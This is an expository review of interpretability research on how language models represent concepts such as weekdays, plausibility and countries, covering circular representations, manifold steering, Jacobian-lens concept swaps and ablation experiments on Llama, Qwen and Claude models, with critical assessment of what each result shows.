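No single direction can hold the days of the week in order without putting Sunday far from Monday. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange them in a circle instead, and do the same with months. If Monday is day 0, an ideal circle places day d at

(cos(360° × d/7), sin(360° × d/7)).

Each day is then about 51° around the circle from the one before, and Sunday is next to Monday. A model could also use the circle to calculate, because "two days from Monday" would be a turn of about 103°.

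Engels and colleagues tested the models on such sums, with 49 questions about days and 144 about months. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, has the circles but does very badly at the sums, so a circle isn't enough for a model to calculate. The circle may come directly from the training text, where neighbouring days probably appear in similar contexts. In newer models the circle does affect behaviour. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), Engels and colleagues systematically changed what the models did by editing the circular representation.

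Such edits are good evidence for the second claim, but they don't show that the model calculates by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3.1 works out "six months after August". The model seems to add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, then converts the sum back into a position on the circle in its late layers. The same 28 neurons do the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Moving "August" to "September" on the circle would change the answer even if the model doesn't calculate this way, because the adder would receive a 9 instead of an 8. The circle represents the input and the result, but the calculation happens elsewhere. The shared adder is still some evidence against the view that models rely on a separate rule for each kind of question.

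### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line, so if the days of the week are arranged in a circle, steering from one day to another takes the activation off the circle. Halfway from Tuesday to Friday, it is less than a quarter of the radius from the centre and not close to any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this with steering along the curve. They asked Llama-3.1 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages in calendar order. If s(u) is the point on this curve at position u, the two ways of moving from a first day to a second are

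straight: h(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the two days, and u₀ and u₁ are their positions on the curve.

Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any one day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without edits. For weekdays, the score was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages showed the same pattern.

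Some of this follows from how the curve was built. It passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, so anything that moves along it from Tuesday to Friday has to pass the points where the model normally answers "Wednesday" and "Thursday". A second experiment largely avoids this problem by specifying a natural sequence of outputs and using an optimisation procedure to search for activations that produce it. The activations it found lay closer to the curve than a straight path does. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for the straight path. For ages, they scored only 0.47, against 0.24.

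They also placed arbitrary words on a 5×5 grid and gave the model a random walk over it, much like the fruit grid of Matsutani and colleagues. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the predicted position up or down the grid with almost no horizontal change. The grid exists only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it from the training text. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to supporting the fourth claim, that the model uses relations between representations that match the domain. But layer 28 is close to the output, so the arrangement there may reflect the answers the model is about to give.

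Gupta and colleagues therefore steered the same model at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Moving along the circle barely changed the later activations or the output near each weekday, but changed both quickly between two days. At layer 28 the change was smoother, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The early layers seem to treat the circle as seven separate states.

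If the circle were continuous, a point between Wednesday and Thursday should have a meaning, most obviously late Wednesday evening. Engels and colleagues had found that earlier times of day shift the activation for a weekday towards the previous day, and later times towards the next. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this for clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then had the model continue "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards the next or the previous day. The predicted hour hardly changed. A separate direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours.

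In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages that end in the name of a day, the activations also form seven clusters with little between them. The clusters are arranged around the circle in calendar order, but the model represents the time of day elsewhere. An experimenter who saw only the circle would probably have concluded that it tracked the time of day too.

### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

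A world model should also contain some idea of what can happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied four kinds of event: commonplace (cooling a drink with ice), improbable (cooling it with snow), impossible (cooling it with fire) and nonsensical (cooling it with yesterday).

The obvious test of whether a model can judge plausibility is to compare the probabilities it assigns to whole sentences, and models do badly on it. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that under certain conditions all the models they tested did worse than chance. The models rated it more probable that a car was given a parking ticket by a brake than by an unlikely but possible ticket-giver. "Brake" is closely associated with "car", and sentence probability reflects such associations as well as everything else that makes a text likely.

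Lepori and colleagues examined the models' activations instead. For each pair of categories, they took pairs of sentences that differ only in the kind of event and averaged the difference between their activations at the full stop to get a direction. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along that direction. They built the directions from sentences whose impossible events break physical laws, such as baking a cake inside a freezer. They then tested them on other sets with other kinds of violation, such as a person born with two wings or a laptop that buys a teacher.

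In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions separated every pair of categories that could be tested this way at least as well as sentence probability did. They also worked on sentences chosen to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words and so can't be separated by counting words. Results in smaller models were mixed. As models get larger or train for longer, nonsensical events separate from the rest first. The distinction between improbable and impossible events appears last, and young children also struggle with it.

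People don't always agree on what is possible, and the directions partly reflect this disagreement. Lepori and colleagues measured how far each sentence lies along three of the directions, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict from these three numbers how a group of people would classify the sentence. Each time, they tested the model on a sentence left out of the fitting. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. Each number is the predicted or actual share of people who call the event possible.

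| Event | People | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions separate five hours from five years much more clearly than sentence probability does. They place five days in between, and people are split on that case. This is strong evidence for the first claim, because directions found with one kind of impossibility carry over to other kinds and to human judgements that were not used to find them.

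The evidence that models use these directions is weaker. Lepori and colleagues added the directions to two small models as they completed 30 sentence beginnings, and describe the results as preliminary. After "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma-2 normally continued with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering it towards the impossible produced "new song" and "video game", and steering it towards nonsense produced "smile". But after "Someone hit the ball with a", a Llama model steered towards nonsense still produced "bat" and "club".

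Across all the sentences, the steered text became less probable in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to nonsensical. A comparison with random directions of the same size would make this result more convincing, since a strong enough push in any direction makes text less probable. We also can't tell from the directions why the model treats an event as impossible. A model might classify a thousand events correctly without representing concepts such as heat or sleep in a way that connects those events.

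### Following a described situation

A conversation can describe a situation and then change it, so a model has to keep its representation up to date. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRAGWORLD* with short conversations about, for example, who left which fruit in which room. They altered the conversations slightly and asked yes-or-no questions about the result. In one example, speaker A asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and B's reply changes from "he didn't" to "he did". Other alterations swap two objects, change a number, or replace "and" with "or".

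A model counts as robustly accurate on a conversation only if it answers correctly for the original and every altered version. By this strict measure, the best models reached 49% on the hand-altered conversations. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, was right on 79% of the original conversations and 74% of the altered ones. Some models mostly answered "no". The smallest Llama model, for example, was right on 96% of the questions whose answer is "no" and 11% of those whose answer is "yes".

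Some of the mistakes are also debatable. When "all grapefruits are in the playroom" becomes "some grapefruits are in the playroom", the expected answers assume that "some" means "not all", as it usually does in conversation. A model that takes "some" literally can be marked wrong even if it has correctly tracked where the grapefruits are.

The robust accuracy scores are evidence against the fifth claim, coherence, for these particular models. Most of them have 8 billion weights or fewer, and the only closed one is GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Even in these models, the errors don't seem to come from simple forgetting. Llama-3.1 correctly answered 85% of a separate set of questions about who and what the conversation had mentioned so far. Further training on automatically generated conversations raised its robust accuracy from 49% to 59%.

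Vashistha and colleagues also changed the models' activations. While a model processed the original conversation, they replaced the activation at one layer with the one from the altered version and measured how far the answer moved towards the altered one. In an example with a further-trained Phi-3.5-mini, the switch came abruptly between layers 16 and 17. The activations clearly carry information about the alteration that affects the answer. But the edit replaces everything at that layer, so what changed the answer could be a representation of oranges in the garage, or merely a "yes" that the model had already worked out.

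In another experiment, the researchers switched off one component of each layer in turn. In Phi-3.5-mini, this lowered accuracy for three layers and raised it for seven. They conclude that those seven layers contain misleading signals or shortcuts. Switching off the component may instead have made the model less likely to answer "no", which would raise its score even if it followed the conversation no better.

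## Activating and swapping concepts in large language models

Vashistha and colleagues replaced everything at one layer. A more precise edit changes a single concept and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the best-known demonstration in May 2024. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Spies and colleagues used on the maze solvers, on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or included a photograph of it.

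The researchers then held this feature at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public try this version, known as Golden Gate Claude, for a day. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

The feature influences the output, but a feature that only made words about the bridge more probable would have had almost the same effect. The toll is slight evidence that the feature does more than this, since it is a fact about the bridge, but "toll" and "bridge" also often appear together in text. Flipping a disc on the Othello board was more informative because it changed which moves were legal on other squares. The equivalent in a language model would be editing one concept and getting a different word that follows from it only through some fact connecting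 the two.

### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made such an edit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". This is a two-hop question because the answer depends on an unstated intermediate fact, that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer and found a group that represented Texas. When they switched these off and switched on the corresponding features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

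Word promotion can't easily explain this, because the researchers added the concept of California and the model didn't output "California". The part of the model that computes the capital seems to accept any state, or even an empire, as input. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. The model apparently combines a two-step calculation with a learned association, much as Othello-GPT seems to combine a board representation with shortcuts late in the game.

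The experiment covers only a few prompts, and the researchers had to sort features into groups by hand, so we can't infer from it how often such a swap works.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method requires no sorting by hand. For every token in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token, either immediately or later in the text.

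Suppose that raising an activation by 0.01 along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.04 in one text, by 0.02 in another and not at all in a third. The rates of change are 4, 2 and 0, and their average is 2. The J-lens does this for all directions and all tokens at once. Let h(t) be the activation at some layer for the token at position t, and z(t′) the activation at the final layer for the same token or a later one. A matrix that contains the rate at which each entry of z changes with each entry of h is called a Jacobian. The J-lens uses the average Jacobian

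J = E[∂z(t′)/∂h(t)],

where E is the average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand samples of ordinary text. The model already has a matrix W that turns its final activation into a score for every token. To read an earlier activation, the J-lens applies J as a shortcut through all the remaining layers and then uses the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)).

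The function "norm" rescales the activation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Each row of the matrix WJ is the direction for one token at that layer, so "spider" and "ant" each have their own direction.

The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more probable, so a Jacobian from that question alone would mix the spider direction with the answer. Across a thousand unrelated texts, these effects should mostly cancel and leave what the texts have in common, the tendency to output "spider".

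Neel Nanda, who worked on the linear probes for Othello-GPT and now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests why a direction for saying a word should also be the direction a model uses for the concept. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he explains that when a model processes the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them the text will need. Many later computations may use "basketball", so one consistent direction for it would be efficient. Some of those computations end with the model outputting the word, so a method for finding what causes that output should find roughly the same direction. For this reason, Nanda regards the J-lens as an approximation, and he expects its errors to cause more problems when editing activations than when reading them.

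The logit lens and the tuned lens are older ways to read words from activations. The logit lens applies W directly to an early activation, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens uses a trained mapping to predict the model's final output. On a question whose intermediate step was the planet Mars and whose answer was "red", the tuned lens already gave "red" 38% of the way through the model, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens predicts the output better, but for that reason it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

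Only a few J-lens directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive strengths. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation between activations. The rest includes much of the information a model needs to process text, such as whether the text is part of a page number or a section heading.

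### Swapping along overlapping directions

J-lens directions overlap, so the simple swap from the first section doesn't work exactly. Gurnee and colleagues solve this by first working out how much of each direction is needed to build the activation. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions to be exchanged, the strengths are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the approximate inverse of V. The swap is then

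h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two numbers in c.

In the earlier toy example, h was (4, 1, 2), "spider" lay along a = (1, 0, 0), and "ant" lay along the overlapping direction b = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product gave "ant" a strength of 3.2, but most of that came from the overlap with "spider". The new method decomposes h into 3.25a + 1.25b + (0, 0, 2), so "spider" has a strength of 3.25 and "ant" has a strength of 1.25. Swapping these strengths gives h′ = (3.2, 2.6, 2), with the third entry unchanged.

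### Spiders, rhymes and opposites

The change from 8 legs to 6 described in the first section comes from this study. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to find "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer, and swapped it for "ant" at every token position. The direction for "ant" is constructed to make the model more likely to say "ant", so the swap could have simply made it answer "ant" instead of "6".

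In an example involving planning, the model had to continue a rhyming couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens found "fight", and the line the model wrote ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model seems to choose earlier words to suit a rhyme it has not yet written.

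In a third case, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). Nanda is more cautious about this result, because English and Chinese tokens for the same word probably have similar directions. The edit to "big" may therefore have changed 大 directly, without the model translating anything.

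Nanda was particularly impressed by an experiment in which the model read a list of its past choices between A and B, ending in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose again with a single letter. At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these strategies between the two prompts made the model switch after the happy outcome and repeat after the sad one. Nanda sees no good reason why the model would represent a strategy at a full stop unless it computes the strategy there and uses it afterwards.

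The J-lens can also show several steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the J-lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the layers. The next result, 42, reached the top about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Editing the activations showed that the same depths matter for the answer. Nanda notes that this also holds for directions computed without the J-lens, from average differences between activations.

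### How often the swap works, and why

Because individual examples may succeed by luck, Gurnee and colleagues assembled 50 two-hop questions and replaced the intermediate concept in each with a random one from the same category. A trial counted as a success only if the answer that fits the new concept became the most probable output. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage to the activations would rarely produce that specific answer, so these rates are good evidence for the second of the five claims, that the models use the information.

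But the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8". If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" would also swap some "8" for "6", and the model could change its answer without looking up how many legs an ant has. To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers themselves at different depths. If swapping the concepts worked only because of a hidden answer, both swaps should start working at the same depth. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, when the model had apparently identified the animal but not yet computed the number of legs.

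This control is convincing only if the J-lens captures answers as well as it captures intermediate concepts. If its direction for "8" poorly matched the one the model uses in its middle layers, swapping answers would seem to work only in later layers, even if the answer were already present in the middle ones. As we will see, the J-lens does seem to be less accurate for numbers.

The researchers also tested whether the swap depends on the J-space or would work with any direction for the intermediate concept. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways and contained different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. This gave them a direction for each concept, such as "China", without using the J-lens. They split each direction into the part that can be built from J-lens directions, which typically explains 10 to 15%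 of its variation, and the rest. Then they tried the swap with each part on 90 two-hop questions.

| What the edit exchanged | New answer became most probable |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| Only the J-space part of the averaged directions | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 28% |
| Only the remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the direction but changes the answer less than half as often. This effect nearly disappears when the experimenters hold the concept's J-space strengths at their original values. Later layers seem to translate the remainder back into the J-space before they use it.

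The J-space was bound to do well to some extent, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output. But this selection doesn't guarantee an effect that depends on a fact about the concept, such as the answer "6" after a swap to "ant". The averaged directions come from several different questions about each concept, and a small common part of them works in new questions. This is some evidence for the third claim, that one representation serves many tasks.

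### Replications in other models

Anthropic's researchers tested the company's own models, whose weights are not public. The company gave Nanda an early draft to review, and he and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. They built their J-lens from 25 samples of text instead of a thousand, which probably made little difference because ten samples worked nearly as well on Claude.

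Nanda accepts the main claim that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He says he replicated the core findings, but the results of individual experiments were more mixed. Swapping English words successfully changed answers in other languages. Swaps had a weak positive effect when the model had to think of something and name it. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of a mistake in the replication or because Qwen is less capable.

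The most relevant result is that swapping the intermediate concept in two-hop questions changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer was always more effective. This is what we would expect if the intermediate swap worked only through its overlap with the answer.

Nanda describes how a model could name the capital of the country that makes champagne without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for "capital city", the model could derive "French" from champagne and "capital" from the wording at the same time, and add them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's vector, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", suggests something similar. Nanda considers this unlikely in Claude because of the difference in depth, but suspects it explains the Qwen result. His questions had to be easy enough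 for Qwen, and many may have involved pairs like France and Paris.

This alternative counts against the idea that the model reasons in steps, but not against world models. If the directions for countries and capitals differ by a constant "capital of" vector, then the relation between the representations matches a relation in the world, which is part of the fourth claim. So far, the evidence for reasoning in steps comes only from Claude, and the one outside attempt to reproduce it gave the opposite result.

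Nanda and his colleagues also used the J-lens on ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues, and found single Chinese tokens from Qwen's vocabulary that mean "what does this mean" and "this sentence". Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the researchers subtracted the directions for these tokens, it praised the egg as a nutritional powerhouse. Removing the directions had little effect, so they had to push the activation past the point of removal, and they can't exclude that the push just impaired the model. They also chose this example to illustrate the effect.

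Tests on smaller models have been less careful. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, applies the J-lens to a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights and 34 layers. For the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the word "spiders" ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens found "spider" only after layer 26. The test used one sentence and no swap, so it shows at most that the information is present.

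The J-lens did much worse in an amateur test on GPT-2, a model family from 2019. In the smallest version, which has 124 million weights, it was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next token in all 11 layers tested. In a version with 355 million weights, it was better in only one of 23 layers, and by a negligible margin. Building the lens from five times as much text didn't help.

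Some of this was to be expected, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens is also worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token through most of the network. They regard this as a strength, since they want the steps before the answer. A test for the J-lens should therefore look for a known intermediate concept, or swap one. But in GPT-2, the J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens after the next one. This is more of a problem, because the J-lens is built from effects on later tokens.

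Model size may explain the failure. The smaller GPT-2 has less than 0.5% as many weights as Qwen 3.6 and probably can't answer many two-hop questions. A model that doesn't compute "spider" on the way to "8" doesn't need to store it. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2, which makes it hard to beat. The J-lens trailed by less on later tokens in the larger of the two versions, which fits the size explanation, but two small models aren't enough to establish a trend. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and say they don't know whether small ones have a poorer J-space or none.

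### One swap, many questions

If a swap works for one question, the model may have a single representation of the concept or a separate one for each kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with texts about France's capital, language and continent, such as "The capital of France is". They made the same internal swap of "France" for "China" each time. The model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia, even though the word "France" was still in the text.

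Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes from this example that the answers must all depend on a shared representation of the country. Its argument is that if questions about capitals, languages and continents each relied on their own record of the country, a single edit could have altered only one of the answers, but all of them changed.

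The results were less consistent in the full experiment, which covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions, and the same twelve swaps were tested on each question. The correct new answer became the most probable output in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

Success varied widely by category. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials. The six failures involved at most six of the twelve swaps, so at least half the swaps changed all four answers correctly. Number-word swaps failed in all 48 trials at normal strength. The other 96 trials, on months and animals, produced 34 successes, most of them for months. Swaps between animals rarely worked, so the spider-to-ant swap is a favourable case even among animals.

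France and China are even less typical of the experiment as a whole. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) interpret the reuse of one representation as matching "global availability", the central idea of a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. A globally available representation should be usable for any task. The results support this for countries, but provide little evidence of how far it holds for other concepts.

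### What a failed swap means

Claude may still have a shared representation of animals or numbers despite the failed swaps. After a failed swap, the original answer usually remained the most probable, and the new one often appeared further down the list. This suggests that the edits were in the right direction but too weak, as does the improvement at double strength. However, stronger edits are not always better, since the effect of steering need not grow in proportion to its strength.

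The best predictor of success was how strongly the original concept was present before the edit, measured by how closely the activation pointed along the concept's J-lens direction. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. The formula for the swap explains part of this pattern. In the toy example, the strengths were 3.25 and 1.25, so the exchange moved each of them by 2. If they had been 0.3 and 0.1, it would have moved them by only 0.2. When the J-lens barely detects a concept, the swap barely changes the activation, so a failed swap is almost no evidence of how the model represents the concept.

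The model may still represent the concept strongly along another direction. The J-lens has one direction per token, but many concepts don't correspond to a single token. For the composer Tchaikovsky, it has only a direction for the fragment "tch". Gurnee and colleagues therefore collected passages that end just before a given word and used the average activation at that point to find a direction for the whole word. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven this way changed the answer to a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Across 112 swaps, the ordinary J-lens did much worse with multi-token concepts than with single-token ones. The new method did about equally well with both, so at least some failures are due to the J-lens.

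Number words are single tokens, so this doesn't directly explain why they failed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may either represent small numbers along different directions from those for saying the number words, or calculate with them outside the J-space. Only the second possibility would limit how widely the model shares its representations. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes some uses of the passage's language but not others, which suggests that such separate routes exist.

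Successful swaps also show less than Anthropic concludes. The researchers made each swap at every token position and across a band of layers. If the model kept one copy of "France" for questions about capitals and another for questions about languages, at different positions or layers, the swap would have changed both as long as they lay along the J-lens directions. The experiment therefore shows that several computations encode countries in the same way, but not that they read from the same location. An edit at a single position and layer could help to test that.

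A common code still matters because it is hard to reconcile with the most fragmented version of the rules-of-thumb view, in which each kind of question has its own way of recognising France. It does fit a milder version, in which separate rules such as "if China, then Asia" and "if China, then Beijing" all use the same input. In a neural network, knowing facts about countries may largely consist of having separate rules that share an input in this way.

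The J-lens also cannot show how concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" gives three concepts but not the connections between them. "The spider eats the ant" and "the ant eats the spider" could produce the same list. A world model would have to represent which animal eats which, and swapping one word's direction for another's doesn't test whether the language model does this.

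## Suppressing concepts: which abilities fail and which survive

A successful swap shows that a concept can change a model's answer, but not that the model needs the concept. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" could work because later layers can use whichever animal is inserted, even if the model normally gets from "webs" to "8" by a more direct path, like the one from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppression tests whether the model can answer without the concept. If it still answers 8 after an experimenter removes "spider", it seems to have another way to reach the answer.

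Either result can mislead. The answer may get worse only because removing "spider" also weakens concepts whose directions overlap with its own. Or the answer may stay correct because another part of the network compensates, even though the model normally uses "spider".

### Removal and repair

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used suppression in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a language model uses the information a probe can read from it. They trained a linear probe to recover a property such as a word's part of speech, removed the direction the probe had found, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until linear probes could no longer recover the property, then measured how much worse the model had become at predicting words. They found that the model did not necessarily need a property just because a probe could read it easily.

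Removing one direction after another also destroys unrelated information. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *LEACE* with a formula for the smallest edit that defeats every linear probe. A linear probe can do no better than guessing exactly when the average activation is the same whether or not the concept applies:

E[h′ | spider] = E[h′ | no spider]

The edit only has to make these two averages equal. Non-linear traces of the concept can remain, and the later layers of a transformer may still be able to use them because those layers are not linear.

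A harder problem is that models can compensate for the parts that are switched off. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer of a language model, which moves information between tokens, and found that a later layer compensated for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. Something similar may explain why closing a corridor in the maze networks was harder than opening one.

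*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens study, contains a more direct sign that later layers can restore a concept. On two-hop questions, swapping only the part of a concept outside the J-space had almost no effect once Gurnee and colleagues held the J-space fixed. When Claude had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, the same kind of swap put the new item among the five most probable outputs in 5% of trials, and in none with the J-space held fixed. In the few successful trials, later layers had apparently copied the new item into the J-space. A concept removed from the J-space at a single layer is therefore likely to come back.

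### Fourteen tasks without the strongest concepts

Gurnee and colleagues then made a much broader edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At every token position, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and removed whatever the activation contained of each. If V is a matrix whose columns are these ten directions, the smallest change that achieves this is

h′ = h − VV⁺h.

The researchers applied the ablation across a band of layers, so if the network restores a concept within the band, the ablation can remove it again. The light, medium and heavy versions cover different ranges of layers. To avoid deleting the answer itself, the researchers spared the directions for the ten tokens to which the intact model assigned the highest probabilities.

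The intact model answered almost all two-hop questions correctly, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. The same kind of edit changed most next-token predictions on ordinary text far less. The researchers then tested fourteen tasks.

Performance on five of the tasks hardly dropped even under heavy ablation: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer out of a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. On seven others, performance fell well below that of an intact smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. These were two-hop questions, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, translation, writing sonnets, and decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed amount. The remaining two tasks used the same set of school mathematics problems, once with written steps and once without.

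As a control, the researchers removed random directions over the medium band of layers. This control can be too weak, because a random direction usually overlaps very little with an activation, so removing it changes little. In a related experiment, they had the model narrate its stream of consciousness and scaled the control edits to match the size of the ablation. The ablation made the narration much more detached and mechanical, while the control edits had little effect. The size of the edit can't easily explain the task results either, since an edit that was simply too large should also have harmed multiple-choice answers. But the ablation isn't perfectly selective. *J-Space* notes that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can also make the text less coherent.

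Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse and classify text without these directions, but can no longer work out an abstract description of a situation and generate text from it. I think the problem has more to do with generating text than with abstraction, because multiple-choice and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, but only performance on trivia collapsed. The most obvious difference is that a multiple-choice question includes the right answer. The model seems to retain the facts after the ablation but to be less able to produce them. The researchers spared only candidates for the next token, so the edit may have removed words that the model was preparing to write a little later.

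This explanation doesn't work as well for two-hop questions. The answer is typically a single word, and the edit doesn't suppress that word when the model is about to produce it. The model still fails, which makes two-hop questions the clearest case in which it needs a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The broader division of tasks into "flexible" ones, which need the J-space, and "automatic" ones, which don't, is less secure. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a task as automatic if it survives the ablation, but then calling a task automatic doesn't explain why it survives. They also admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

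### Why written steps help

Suppression hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model can read a written intermediate result, such as "21", from the text instead of having to carry it in the J-space.

The results for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which the model has to solve without writing out the steps, fit this. Replacing the intermediate result 21 with 63 made 133 much more probable, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing the next result, 42, with 63 favoured 70, which is 63 + 7, so the effect of the same number depended on the step at which it was inserted. But replacing the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result appearing there.

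The advantage of written steps also counts against a simpler explanation, that the ablation adds a small risk of error to every token. If it did, it should have harmed written solutions more than direct answers, because they contain many more tokens.

In ordinary text, the predictions that did change often depended on details the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a speech. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its guesses were generic and no longer reflected the particular situation.

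The distance between related words may also matter. Dehaene and colleagues describe preliminary results from sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". Ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing these sequences when many words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

### Removing a single concept

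A narrower edit can show what one concept is needed for. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country described or a different one. They used 63 items on which the intact model did both tasks reliably.

Suppressing "France" between 38% and 54% of the way through the layers left the model able to name France. But when the model was supposed to avoid France, it named France about five times as often as before. Suppressing another country by the same amount did much less harm. Suppressing "France" later, between 75% and 92% of the way through, made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

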